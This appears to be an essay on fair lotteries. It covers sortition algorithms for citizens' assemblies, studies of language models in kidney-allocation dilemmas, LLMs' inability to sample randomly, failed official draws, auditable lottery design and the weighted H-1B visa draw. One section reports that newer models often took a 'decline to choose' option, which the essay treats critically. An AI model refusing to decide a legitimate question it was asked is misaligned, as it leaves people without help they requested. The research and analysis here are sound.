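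Critics doubt that people chosen at random are competent to settle difficult questions. The Athenians seem to have had a similar worry about war, since they elected their generals. Critics also object that voters can't remove a bad assembly member as they can a bad politician. Both objections are weaker against assemblies that only give advice, though such assemblies also have less power to change anything. Political scientists disagree about how much to expect from citizens' assemblies. *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism* (Welp, 2026) argues that they are not a way to restore trust, while *In Switzerland, the real debate on citizens' assemblies begins now* (Heimann, 2026) denies that they are in crisis.

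Self-selection is the objection that matters most for the design of the lottery. Organizers invite people at random, but typically only 2% to 5% accept, and those who do tend to be more educated and more interested in the topic.

### Why a plain draw is not enough

*Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) points out that even a perfect draw from the whole population can produce an unrepresentative panel. If a group makes up 10% of the population, a random panel of 30 will include none of its members about 4% of the time.

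Self-selection makes the problem much worse. Suppose half the population are graduates, and 5,000 invitations produce a pool of 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates. A plain draw for a panel of ten would give everyone in the pool a 10% chance, but it would pick eight graduates on average, and five of each group only about 2% of the time.

Organizers therefore set quotas. If the panel must have five graduates and five non-graduates, each graduate has a 5 in 80 chance (6.25%) and each non-graduate a 5 in 20 chance (25%). Non-graduates are four times as likely to be chosen, although nobody thinks they deserve a seat more.

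This inequality partly corrects an earlier one. About 2,500 of the invitations went to each group, so a randomly chosen graduate or non-graduate on the invitation list had the same 0.2% chance of joining the panel. But that average includes people who would never have accepted, and a graduate who wants to serve still has worse odds than a non-graduate who does.

Quotas also correct only for characteristics that organizers record. The five non-graduates were willing to give up their time for a policy discussion and may differ from other non-graduates in many ways. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), which used a panel recruited by the Sortition Foundation, included political views among its selection factors. It notes that assemblies have not often done this and have ended up politically unbalanced.

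### Optimizing the chances

With one quota category, the organizer can draw five names from each group. Real assemblies often have four to eight categories, such as age, gender, education and region, and each person counts toward a quota in every category. Finding even one panel that meets every quota can be a very hard computing problem.

Older programs built the panel one person at a time. At each step, they chose at random among the people who seemed unlikely to make the quotas hard to meet later. This usually produced a valid panel, but nobody had decided what each person's odds of being selected should be.

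Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, draw a whole panel instead of one person after another. If $\lambda_P$ is the probability of drawing panel $P$, person $i$'s selection probability is the total probability of all the panels that include them:

$$\pi_i = \sum_{P \ni i} \lambda_P$$

The Leximin algorithm chooses the panel probabilities that make the lowest $\pi_i$ as high as possible. It then raises the second-lowest as far as it can without reducing the lowest, and so on. The averaging argument against lotteries doesn't apply to this objective, because picking any one panel for certain gives everyone outside it a chance of zero, which is the worst possible result.

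Suppose eight people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. A valid panel therefore pairs either a female graduate with a male non-graduate or a female non-graduate with a male graduate. The volunteers below can form nine valid panels, eight of the first kind and one of the second.

| Volunteers | Every valid panel equally likely | Raise the lowest chance | Reduce the highest chance |
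|---|---|---|---|
| 4 female graduates | 22% each | 20% each | 17% each |
| 2 male non-graduates | 44% each | 40% each | 33% each |
| 1 female non-graduate | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 1 male graduate | 11% | 20% | 33% |

If all nine panels are equally likely to be drawn, the last two people have only an 11% chance of being selected, because they appear on a single panel. Leximin makes that panel more likely and raises the lowest chance to 20%. It can't give everyone the average chance of 25%, because there are twice as many female graduates as male non-graduates to serve with them.

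A real pool has far too many possible panels to list; there are more than $10^{29}$ ways to choose 20 people from 250 volunteers. Leximin starts with a few valid panels and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it and recalculates. It stops when no other panel would help, usually with a fairly small set of panels.

### How much fairer is it?

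Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real assemblies to compare Leximin with Legacy, the step-by-step program that the Sortition Foundation had used before. The table shows five of these assemblies.

| Organizer | Pool | Panel | Average chance | Lowest chance, Legacy | Lowest chance, Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | at most 0.03% | 2.4% |
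| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | at most 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |

In nine of the ten assemblies, Legacy gave at least one person a chance of selection close to zero. These people tended to have several characteristics that were overrepresented in the pool. They were probably more likely than average to volunteer, but not by enough to offset their low chance of selection. In the median assembly, the average chance was more than 100 times the lowest, and nobody can be 100 times as likely as average to accept an invitation when the average acceptance rate is 2% to 5%.

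Leximin also raised many volunteers' chances of selection. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under Legacy than anyone had under Leximin.

Leximin maximizes the lowest chance, so it was bound to do better on that measure. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, is a more independent test. Leximin lowered it by 0.05 to 0.16 in nine assemblies and hardly at all in the tenth. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, later compared the two programs on 47 assemblies and found a more modest difference, with average Gini coefficients of 0.505 for Legacy and 0.441 for Leximin. The lowest chance averaged 2.1% under Legacy and 8.0% under Leximin.

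### Letting the public see the draw

Volunteers cannot easily check whether a computer's draw was fair. In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) propose converting the optimized lottery into a numbered list of 1,000 panels, which may include repeats. The organizer publishes the list without names and tells volunteers which panels they are on. Someone on 67 of the 1,000 panels has a 6.7% chance of serving. Lottery machines then draw three digits in public, and the panel with that number serves. Organizers in Michigan chose a panel on COVID-19 this way in 2020.

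Converting the lottery changes people's chances slightly, because every panel's probability has to be a multiple of one in 1,000. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia prove that nobody's chance needs to change by more than the panel size divided by the number of panels listed. For a panel of 35, that limit is 3.5 percentage points, which would be more than half of a 6.7% chance. Across 11 real assemblies, however, their best method lowered the smallest chance by at most 0.21 points.

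People watching the public draw can see that each listed panel has the same chance, but not whether the organizer made the best possible list. A volunteer who is on only 20 panels, for example, can't tell whether a fairer list would have included them more often. Checking the computation behind the draw requires other methods.

### Volunteers who lie

Quotas also give people a reason to misreport who they are, and organizers can't check opinions the way they can check age. *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a ten-person panel on climate policy, with eight seats for people who are more concerned about climate change and two for people who are less concerned. The pool has 96 more concerned volunteers and four less concerned ones. A more concerned volunteer who answers honestly has an 8 in 96 chance of selection, or about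 8%. By claiming to be less concerned, the same person would have a 2 in 5 chance, or 40%, and might take a seat meant for someone who is less concerned.

The lottery in sortition encourages people to cheat because their odds depend on what they report about themselves, whereas the random check in the certificate example discouraged cheating.

Leximin can make the problem worse. Suppose half of a panel must be concerned about the climate, and half must be graduates. If the pool has many concerned graduates but no unconcerned non-graduates, the concerned graduates can't serve, because the quotas require one unconcerned non-graduate for each of them on the panel. If one of them pretends to be an unconcerned non-graduate, every panel that includes another concerned graduate must also include the liar. Leximin then puts the liar on the panel for certain, to raise the others' chances from zero.

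An algorithm that minimizes the highest chance removes most of this incentive, but it often leaves some volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimizes

$$\frac{\text{highest chance}}{\text{average chance}} + \frac{\text{average chance}}{\text{lowest chance}}$$

For the eight volunteers, this gives the female graduates a chance of about 18%, the male non-graduates 35% and the other two 29%. In seven of nine real assemblies, the highest and lowest chances were each within 10% of the best that any algorithm could achieve for that measure alone. In four of those seven, the quotas forced at least one volunteer onto every panel, so the highest chance was 100% under any algorithm, which makes the result slightly less impressive.

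Organizers can also try to make lying less useful by recruiting a larger pool, which puts a liar in a bigger group, or by dropping quotas for characteristics that make people especially likely to volunteer. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues found that doubling the pool would make lying much less useful under algorithms that limit high chances of selection, but not under Leximin. Dropping a quota is cheaper than recruiting more people, but it may lose the representation the quota was meant to protect.

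### The same chances from more panels

Two lotteries can give every person the same chance of selection but differ in which people can be selected together. Suppose four people are competing for two seats. A coin toss between the first two people and the last two gives everyone a 50% chance, and so does a random draw from all six possible pairs. But under the coin toss, the first person can never serve with the third.

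De Azevedo and Gölz found that this matters for real assemblies, because Leximin and Goldilocks normally use only a small set of panels. In one test, they removed the quotas for one category, such as age, and checked how often the panels met them anyway. For many categories, the optimized lotteries had no chance of meeting the quotas because every panel in the set missed them. This is a real weakness because assemblies always leave some relevant characteristics without quotas.

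Their alternative, MaxEntropy, makes every valid panel equally likely. It is easy to explain as drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel meets them. The actual program takes shortcuts because this could take far too long. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. However, as with the eight volunteers, people who appear on few valid panels have a low chance of being selected. Across the 47 assemblies, the lowest chance averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under Leximin.

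A second version takes the selection chances from Leximin or Goldilocks as targets and looks for the most random lottery that matches them. With Leximin's chances, its panels were about as varied as MaxEntropy's, so Leximin's narrow range of panels came from how it calculates the lottery, not from its pursuit of equal chances. The second version is slower, and with Leximin's targets it finished only 48 of the 86 problems in the time allowed.

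Spreading the lottery over so many panels makes a public draw less precise. The organizer can list a random sample of panels, but with 1,000 volunteers and 10,000 listed panels, the guarantee is only that everyone's chance will probably be within 2.5 percentage points of the intended one. De Azevedo and Gölz have released the software and are adding MaxEntropy to Panelot, a website that organizers already use to run Leximin.

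### Before and after the draw

Researchers have also started to optimize other stages of selection. In Germany, municipalities hold residents' contact details, and organizers can work with only a limited number of municipalities. *City Sampling for Citizens’ Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) develops ways to choose a few cities while giving every resident of the country the same chance of an invitation. A simple version is to select cities with chances proportional to their population and send the same number of letters to each selected city. A city of 100,000 is then ten times as likely to be selected as a town of 10,000, but if it is selected, each of its residents is a tenth as likely to get a letter. Once the organizer has chosen the cities, people who live elsewhere have no chance of an invitation, so the chances are equal only ex ante.

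Members also drop out. *Alternates, Assemble!* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) optimizes the choice of substitutes. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2026) instead tries to choose a panel that will still be representative after unknown members leave. It models this as a game against an opponent who controls the dropouts, much as MERIT is designed for the least favorable ranking. When the energy panel needed seven new members partway through, the organizers used market research methods to find people who filled the specific gaps.

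### Optimizing lotteries for other goods

In sortition, leximin picks the option with the highest value, as argmax does, but its options are lotteries instead of people. A random draw from the chosen lottery then selects the people. The conference software that caps each reviewer's chance of getting a paper works similarly. Flanigan and colleagues suggest that their framework could also help allocate classrooms to charter schools or match donors and patients in kidney exchanges.

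Sortition's goal of equal chances is harder to transfer to other allocation decisions than its method. The goal is natural for a citizens' assembly because nobody has a stronger claim to a seat than anyone else. But patients waiting for a kidney may have unequal claims, and *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* suggests that equal chances would then fail to show equal respect for the stronger claims.

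Sortition and kidney allocation also have different reasons for unequal odds. Non-graduates in the example have a 25% chance because few of them volunteered and the panel needs their perspective. A kidney patient doesn't represent anyone, so the number of similar people on the waiting list is no reason to change that patient's odds.

Assembly organizers don't score volunteers on ability, so they also avoid the hardest question about lotteries in hiring, which is how much expected success to give up. Suppose the company with five applicants and two places accepts 1.60 expected successes instead of 1.62 in order to raise the lowest chance of selection as far as possible. A is certain of a place, B has an 87.5% chance, and C, D and E have about 4% each. Nearly nine-tenths of the loss comes from giving E, clearly the weakest applicant, that 4% chance.

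At the same cost, the company could get the partial lottery instead by giving A a place, excluding E and raising the lowest chance among B, C and D. But it would first have to decide that those three have equal claims and that E has none, which the optimization can't determine.

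## Do language models draw lots when people would?

Organizers of a citizens' assembly decide to hold a lottery before they know who will volunteer. A doctor who asks a language model which of two patients should get a kidney leaves open whether to use a lottery at all. The model could name a patient or recommend a coin toss, and if it recommends a toss, the doctor might ask it to toss the coin too.

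### Two patients and one kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave such choices to nine language models from 2024 and 2025 and compared their answers with those people had given in earlier studies. Each of the 14 scenarios described two patients by age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependents. In nine scenarios, the patients differed in only one of these. The other five involved a trade-off, such as a 32-year-old with two dependents against an 18-year-old with none. Each model went through all 14 scenarios 60 times.

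People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of their answers. The eight models with a comparable reported figure departed from their own usual choice less often, from 0.2% of answers for Llama 3.3 (2 of 840) to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku (52 of 840).

The human figure measures disagreement among many people, each of whom may have been quite sure, while the model figures measure how often one system changes its answer. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital would consult the same model repeatedly. That is a good reason to worry about the effect on patients, but it doesn't show that any individual person leaves more to chance than a model does.

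A model's consistency is also poor evidence that a case is clear. Choosing between the 32-year-old with two dependents and the 18-year-old with none, GPT-4o picked the 18-year-old every time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the 32-year-old in 97% of runs. The order of description can also break a tie, as alphabetical order can, without anyone having decided that it should. When the researchers described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its preferred patient in five of the 14 scenarios.

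### Offering a coin

The models might have seemed decisive only because they had to name a patient. Dickerson and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a third option, "Flip a coin." People chose it across most of the scenarios, but the models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but much less often than people did.

The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing: both patients deserve the kidney, neither deserves it, they are too similar, or "I need more information." The wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still seldom took the third option.

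Next, the researchers trained four smaller open models on decisions from 132 people, each of whom had judged 40 pairs of patients with the coin available. The models trained on 30 of each person's decisions and then predicted the other ten. The best of them, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 45% correct to 66%, about as good as simple statistical models trained on the same data.

All four models flipped coins after training, though none had before. However, more than 60% of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

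This result may be less bad than it sounds. If people flipped a coin in a fifth of cases, for example, 80% of the flips by a model that flipped at random would be in cases the person had decided. The models also saw only descriptions of the patients, with nothing to identify the person deciding, and people differ. A small neural network trained on 20 decisions from a single person correctly predicted 76% of that person's other decisions, compared with 67% for a network trained on everyone's decisions together. The trained models may have learned roughly how often people flip without learning who flips or when.

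### Newer models that prefer to randomize

Three of the same researchers later got nearly the opposite result. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of these both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The two patients were identical except that Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or abuse drugs. Patient B had stopped, and a doctor expected both patients to do equally well after a transplant.

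| | Choose Patient A | Choose Patient B | Decide randomly |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67.6% | 3.2% | about 29% |
| Models | most of the rest | few | 82.6% |

The models rated Patient B nearly as responsible for the behavior as people did, but they rated it more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people).

In Broome's terms, this is a disagreement about claims more than about lotteries. If past smoking doesn't weaken a patient's claim, the two claims are equal and fairness favors a lottery. If it does, there is a case for giving Patient A the kidney or at least better odds.

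Hosseini and colleagues explain the contrast with the kidney study similarly, saying that the earlier models made choices based on age and dependents but not on blame for an illness. That is plausible, but only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies, and neither study gave the newer models the original 14 scenarios, so some of the change could come from differences between the models.

It is also unclear how much of the preference is for a lottery and how much is for not choosing. In a follow-up, five models took the third option in 79.3% of trials when it was "decide randomly" and 73.5% when it was "flip a coin." They still took it in 59.1% of trials when it was "decline to choose," which offers neither patient a fair chance.

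The models' written reasoning supports the fairness explanation. In 97% of the 279 trials where a model rated the patient highly responsible but still randomized, its reasoning acknowledged that responsibility and then appealed to fairness. That figure comes from a keyword search, though, and fairness is an easy justification to give for a random choice. The share of random choices also depended on the setting, falling from 83% to 64% across all 19 configurations when each question came in a separate conversation.

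### Can a model toss the coin?

A language model that recommends a draw may not be able to carry one out randomly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a coin flip 200 times and got heads 85% of the time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls.

Results were even worse with unequal odds. GPT-4o answered A every time when told to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it switched to B when the researchers swapped the odds. Yet it gave the correct 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution instead of drawing from it. If a hospital asked such a model to run a weighted lottery, the stronger claimant would always win, just as under argmax.

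More recent models have the same problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models by telling them to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each chose one of the servers only about once in 1,000 times. If the servers had been four patients, one patient would have had about a 0.1% chance of being chosen instead of 25%.

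*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) has the closest test to an ordinary lottery. It asked models to shuffle lists of up to five items and scored them on which item came first, as in a draw for a single place. A model passed on a list if a lenient statistical test couldn't distinguish 100 of its shuffles from fair ones. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on none of the lists. The best models, including some very small ones, passed on about 37%, and an ordinary random number generator passed on all of them.

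The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to be part of the cause. Jang and colleagues compared three models before and after such training, measuring how much probability would have to move between answers to match the requested odds. For Qwen 2.5 7B, this share rose from 20% to 54% after the training. Users usually want the best answer every time they ask a question, but answering that way doesn't work for a lottery.

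Showing a model its earlier draws evens out how often it picks each option but creates a new pattern. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro then tended to avoid numbers it had recently picked. An applicant who knew the recent winners could use this pattern to predict the next draw, as they could if the model simply alternated between groups.

Models do much better if someone gives them a random number. To choose among seven colors, a model can divide the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, one for each color, and pick the color whose part contains the number. Qwen 3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this well enough to pass a test of whether they chose each of ten digits with equal probability. But an ordinary program can do the same arithmetic with less risk of error.

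Letting the model write code doesn't fully solve the problem either. Gemini's code called a standard random number generator but usually didn't set a seed, and the environment that ran the code appeared to start from the same state each time, so the results repeated. Telling Gemini 3 Pro to use the current time as a seed fixed this, but Gemini 2.5 didn't always follow the same instruction.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) tests 11 models on 15 probability distributions and compares drawing without outside software to doing arithmetic without a calculator. Drawing this way is a reasonable goal for research, but a hospital has no reason to avoid outside software. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for correcting models' draws, but warns that even this method is not a cryptographically secure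 generator, the kind designed to be unpredictable even to an attacker.

### Why temperature is not a lottery

Since language models already pick each token at random, it might seem enough to raise the temperature. Suppose a model can answer "A" or "B," and its internal scores for the two tokens are $z_A$ and $z_B$. At temperature $T$, the odds in favor of A are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(z_A - z_B)/T}$$

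This has the same form as the softmax lottery, but the scores come from training on text and from the wording of the prompt. Odds of 50 to 1 mean that the model is 50 times as likely to write "A," not that Patient A's claim is 50 times as strong.

In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, the gap between the top two scores was over 14. At a temperature of 1, that gives odds of more than a million to one. Odds of 70 to 30 would require a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting was 2.

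A higher temperature also adds chance in the wrong cases, whereas a partial lottery limits it to close ones. If the odds in a close case are 1.2 to 1, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 raises the weaker patient's chance only from 45% to 48%. In a clear case with odds of 1,000 to 1, it raises that chance from about one in 1,000 to one in 33.

The kidney study shows both problems. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o still chose the same patient in all ten runs of 12 of the 14 scenarios. When they could also choose a coin flip, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 nearly always did at this temperature. But they also often produced gibberish, so the researchers had to keep asking until they got a clear decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced only gibberish.

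The odds can also change with the language of the prompt, as they did in GPT 5.1's coin tosses. Across all of Zheng and colleagues' text tasks, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 for evenness in English and 0.18 in Chinese, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. A hospital using the model to draw lots could give patients very different chances depending on the language of its forms.

### What does a person's coin flip mean?

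A model that flipped coins as often as people do, and in the same cases, would not necessarily be fair. Someone who flips a coin between two patients may believe that both deserve an equal chance, but they may also be unable to decide or unwilling to be responsible for a death. Dickerson and colleagues mention that people may hesitate because they feel morally conflicted, are reluctant to control what happens to others, or find the patients too alike to tell apart.

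Only a belief in fair chances is directly a reason for a model to recommend a draw. Reluctance to be responsible explains why a person might want to flip a coin, but the hospital is responsible for the result whether or not its software recommends a draw. If many careful people can't decide between two patients, the patients' claims may be nearly equal, which would support a lottery. But an undecided person may just need more time or another medical test.

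Copying the split in people's votes would be a mistake for a similar reason. Suppose 100 people all rate the strength of Ann's claim to a kidney at 51 and Bob's at 49. A model that copied their votes would always choose Ann, whereas a lottery weighted by the strength of the claims would give Bob a 49% chance. Now suppose 83 people think Ann should certainly get the kidney and 17 think Bob certainly should. Copying the votes would give Bob a 17% chance, although nobody wanted a lottery. Dickerson and colleagues suggest showing users several plausible recommendations and how common each is, which would reveal the disagreement without turning it into odds.

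Researchers could separate the motives by offering people alternatives to the coin flip. Someone who mainly wants to avoid responsibility should be happy to let a colleague decide, and someone who is undecided should welcome more information. Someone who believes in fair chances should turn down both and still want the draw. The 132 people whose decisions trained the models were offered neither alternative, so the training data don't distinguish between their reasons for flipping the coin.

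## Can a machine-run draw be checked, justified and accepted?

An ordinary random number generator avoids the problems of asking a language model to toss a coin, but official draws have gone badly wrong even with simple equipment and nobody trying to cheat.

### Draws that failed

On December 1, 1969, the US Selective Service drew birthdays to set the order in which it would draft young men for the Vietnam War. Officials put the 366 dates into capsules, loaded them into a box month by month and didn't mix them well enough. Dates from late in the year tended to come out early. January dates got an average draft number of 201, and December dates an average of 122. The Selective Service eventually called everyone with a number up to 195, including men born on 26 of the 31 days in December. A fair draw would have included about 16 of those days on average.

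The draw took place on live television, but viewers couldn't see the problem. Statisticians found it afterward by comparing the months. For the next draw, officials used two drums, one for dates and one for draft numbers.

In May 2011, the US State Department told about 22,000 people that they had won a chance to apply for a diversity visa, which is meant for people from countries that send few immigrants to the United States. It then annulled the draw because a programming error had caused about 90% of the winners to come from the first two days of a 30-day application period. Some winners sued, arguing that the selection still counted as random, but a federal judge upheld the annulment and the department held a new draw in July.

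Both faults were large enough to show up in the results, but a fault that helps one person is usually too small to detect that way. Eddie Tipton, who ran information security for an association of US state lotteries, secretly added code that made the winning numbers predictable on a few dates each year. The numbers still looked random, and investigators caught Tipton only after a suspicious prize claim.

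### How to make a draw checkable

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues used the diversity visa lottery to show how an agency could prove that it had followed its own rules. Publishing the program isn't enough, because outsiders can't tell whether the agency really ran that program, or ran it only once. A checkable draw needs a fixed order of events:

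1. The organizer closes the list, gives every applicant a receipt number, and publishes the numbers with each one's weight.
2. The organizer publishes the program and the exact format of the data it will use.
3. The organizer names a public source of randomness and a future time at which to read it.
4. When the value appears, the organizer uses it as the seed, runs the program and publishes the winning numbers.
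5. Anyone who doubts the result runs the same program with the same list and seed.

If the program or the weights have to stay confidential for a while, the organizer can publish a cryptographic hash of the file in step 2, which is a short string that changes completely if even one character of the file changes. When an auditor or the public later sees the file, they can check it against the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed.

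Some institutions publish random values for this purpose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a randomness beacon that releases 512 random bits every minute, signed and timestamped. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, uses public sources such as government lottery results to pick its nominating committee from volunteers. An organizer who doesn't trust any one source can combine several. The seed is then unpredictable as long as at least one source is run honestly and nobody can choose a value after seeing the others.

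A weighted lottery can work the same way. The program combines the seed with each receipt number to get a random-looking number $u_i$ between 0 and 1. If $w_i$ is the person's weight, it calculates

$$\text{key}_i = u_i^{1/w_i}$$

and selects the people with the $k$ highest keys. This gives the same odds as drawing names one at a time with chances proportional to the weights. A person with a weight of 4 has, in effect, the best of four ordinary draws, and beats a person with a weight of 1 four times out of five.

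This method also makes errors easier to correct. Suppose an applicant had a $u$ of 0.60 and a weight of 1, and lost because the lowest winning key was 0.75. With the correct weight of 2, the applicant's key would have been 0.77, enough to win. Correcting one person's weight leaves everyone else's key unchanged, so the organizer can settle the complaint without a new draw, though it may have to find an extra place.

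The organizer must fix every detail before the seed appears, even details that seem harmless, such as how to round the weights or format the receipt numbers. Suppose an official's friend has a 1% chance of winning. If the official can try 100 variations of these details after seeing the seed, there is about a 63% chance that at least one makes the friend win, and each version would look like a proper draw. A fresh seed also helps the draw pass Spiekermann's test, which requires that the loser could easily have won.

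Receipt numbers protect applicants' privacy, but they create another opportunity for fraud. Applicants can check that their own numbers are on the list, but not whether the other numbers belong to real people. An independent auditor could compare the list with the applications. Kroll and colleagues also recommend zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets an agency prove it applied a rule correctly to certain data without revealing the data, although it can't prove that the data are true.

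None of these checks can show that the weights are right. If a biased model gives an applicant half the weight they deserve, everyone who reruns the draw will get the same unfair result. Filler and Brown (2005) argue in *Casting Lots* that government lotteries for property often follow nonrandom decisions that affect who benefits, and that the lottery hides those decisions. They also think officials use lotteries to avoid hard choices about need and merit. Publishing the weights partly answers the first objection. But the most important decision may be who gets into the pool, so an organizer should also publish the eligibility rule and the number of people it excluded.

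### What reasons does the law require?

*Randomization in Adjudication* points out that a judge who decides a case by flipping a coin commits serious misconduct, yet judges tolerate lotteries for military drafts and experimental welfare programs. Most courts even assign cases to judges by lot, which randomizes some results.

American courts have been most hostile to lotteries where there was a fact to establish. In *The Antelope* (1825), the Supreme Court rejected a lower court's proposal to use lots to settle competing claims over Africans captured from a slave ship, and required individual proof instead. By contrast, in *Holmes v. New York City Housing Authority* (1968), the city had about 90,000 applications a year for 10,000 public housing homes. A federal appeals court held that the authority needed clear standards and could choose among equally qualified applicants by lot or in order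 of application.

An applicant who loses can ask for two explanations. One is why the institution used a lottery with those odds, which calls for an argument about the program's purpose and the strength of people's claims. The other is why this applicant lost, and the answer is that their key, the number the draw assigned them, was too low. A notice could give the applicant's weight, chance of selection and key, along with the lowest winning key.

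US administrative law is mainly about the first explanation. Courts can strike down a federal agency's rule if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious," which in practice means the agency ignored an important part of the problem or didn't connect its evidence to its decision. A random result isn't arbitrary in this sense if the agency had good reasons for holding the draw. An agency that uses a carefully calculated score can still lose in court if it can't explain why it used that score. These rules don't apply to private employers.

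The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. An automated draw for jobs or benefits could fall under this rule, since random results still affect people. The organizer would then need a legal ground, such as explicit consent or a law authorizing the draw, and would have to give people meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that providing a complex formula doesn't satisfy this duty. The court suggested that an organization could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

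A weighted lottery can meet that standard for its weights. For example, an organizer could tell an applicant that another year of experience would have raised their chance from 30% to 40%. The applicant's data doesn't explain the result of the draw, so the only other thing to disclose is how the draw worked.

The GDPR's right to human review fits lotteries less well. A reviewer can correct a wrong weight or find a missing application. But if reviewers could give places to applicants who lost the draw but seemed deserving, they would replace the lottery with their own judgment for the people who complained.

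The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision. High-risk uses include hiring, school admissions and access to public benefits. A program that only draws names by a fixed formula probably isn't an AI system under the Act, but a model that sets the weights could be. A company therefore can't avoid explaining its model's scores by adding a lottery at the end. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

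### A weighted lottery for work visas

The H-1B visa lets American employers temporarily hire foreign workers for jobs that require specialized knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. Congress limits new visas to 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees, and demand has exceeded the limit for more than a decade. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) used to give each registration an equal chance of selection. Some companies worked together to register the same person several times, so in 2024 the agency began entering each worker in the draw only once.

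The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) ended the equal odds. Workers now get between one and four entries, depending on how their offered pay compares with the usual pay for the same occupation in the same area. The department used earlier petitions to estimate the share of workers at each wage level. The last two columns show the new odds, calculated from its figures in two ways.

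| Wage level | Share of workers | Entries | Chance with equal odds | Chance in proportion to entries | Chance if nobody can win twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | 28% | 1 | 30% | 15% | 17% |
| II | 55% | 2 | 30% | 31% | 31% |
| III | 12% | 3 | 30% | 46% | 43% |
| IV (highest) | 5% | 4 | 30% | 61% | 52% |

The department projected chances of over 45% at level III and over 61% at level IV, which matches the proportional column. But each worker can win only once, even with several entries. If the agency keeps drawing until it has enough different people, workers at level IV have only about a 52% chance. The department also combined the regular and advanced-degree draws to simplify its estimates, so no column gives a particular worker's exact odds.

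The new draw is a compromise with a rule the department issued in January 2021, which would have ranked workers by wage level and chosen the highest first. The department expected that level I workers would probably not be selected under that rule. A federal court struck it down because the department had issued it improperly. The court did not decide whether ranking by wage was lawful. The department now says that ranking left too little opportunity for entry-level workers, some of whom are highly skilled.

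The department weights the draw mainly because Congress created the program to fill shortages of highly skilled workers, and the department considers pay a reasonable proxy for skill. It also wants to encourage employers to offer higher wages and discourage them from replacing American workers with cheaper foreign ones. Unlike most institutions that worry about people gaming a score, the department wants employers to improve their odds by offering more, as long as they really pay the higher wage. If several employers register the same worker, USCIS uses the lowest wage level. It can also reject a later petition if an employer lowers the pay after being selected as part of an attempt to improve the odds unfairly.

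Wage levels are a flawed proxy because they compare people only within an occupation and area. Critics pointed out that a specialized surgeon earning $300,000 could be at level I, while a landscape architect earning $36,000 could be at level IV and get four times as many entries. Another critic calculated that large outsourcing companies, which the department accuses of exploiting the program, would get about 7% more visas.

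The department answered that it wasn't trying to favor some occupations over others, and cited the median pay of H-1B workers in computing, which rose from $89,253 at level I to $163,257 at level IV. These figures are weak evidence about skill, since employers have to pay more at higher levels. They also don't explain why the landscape architect should have better odds than the surgeon when the stated aim is to favor higher-skilled and higher-paid workers.

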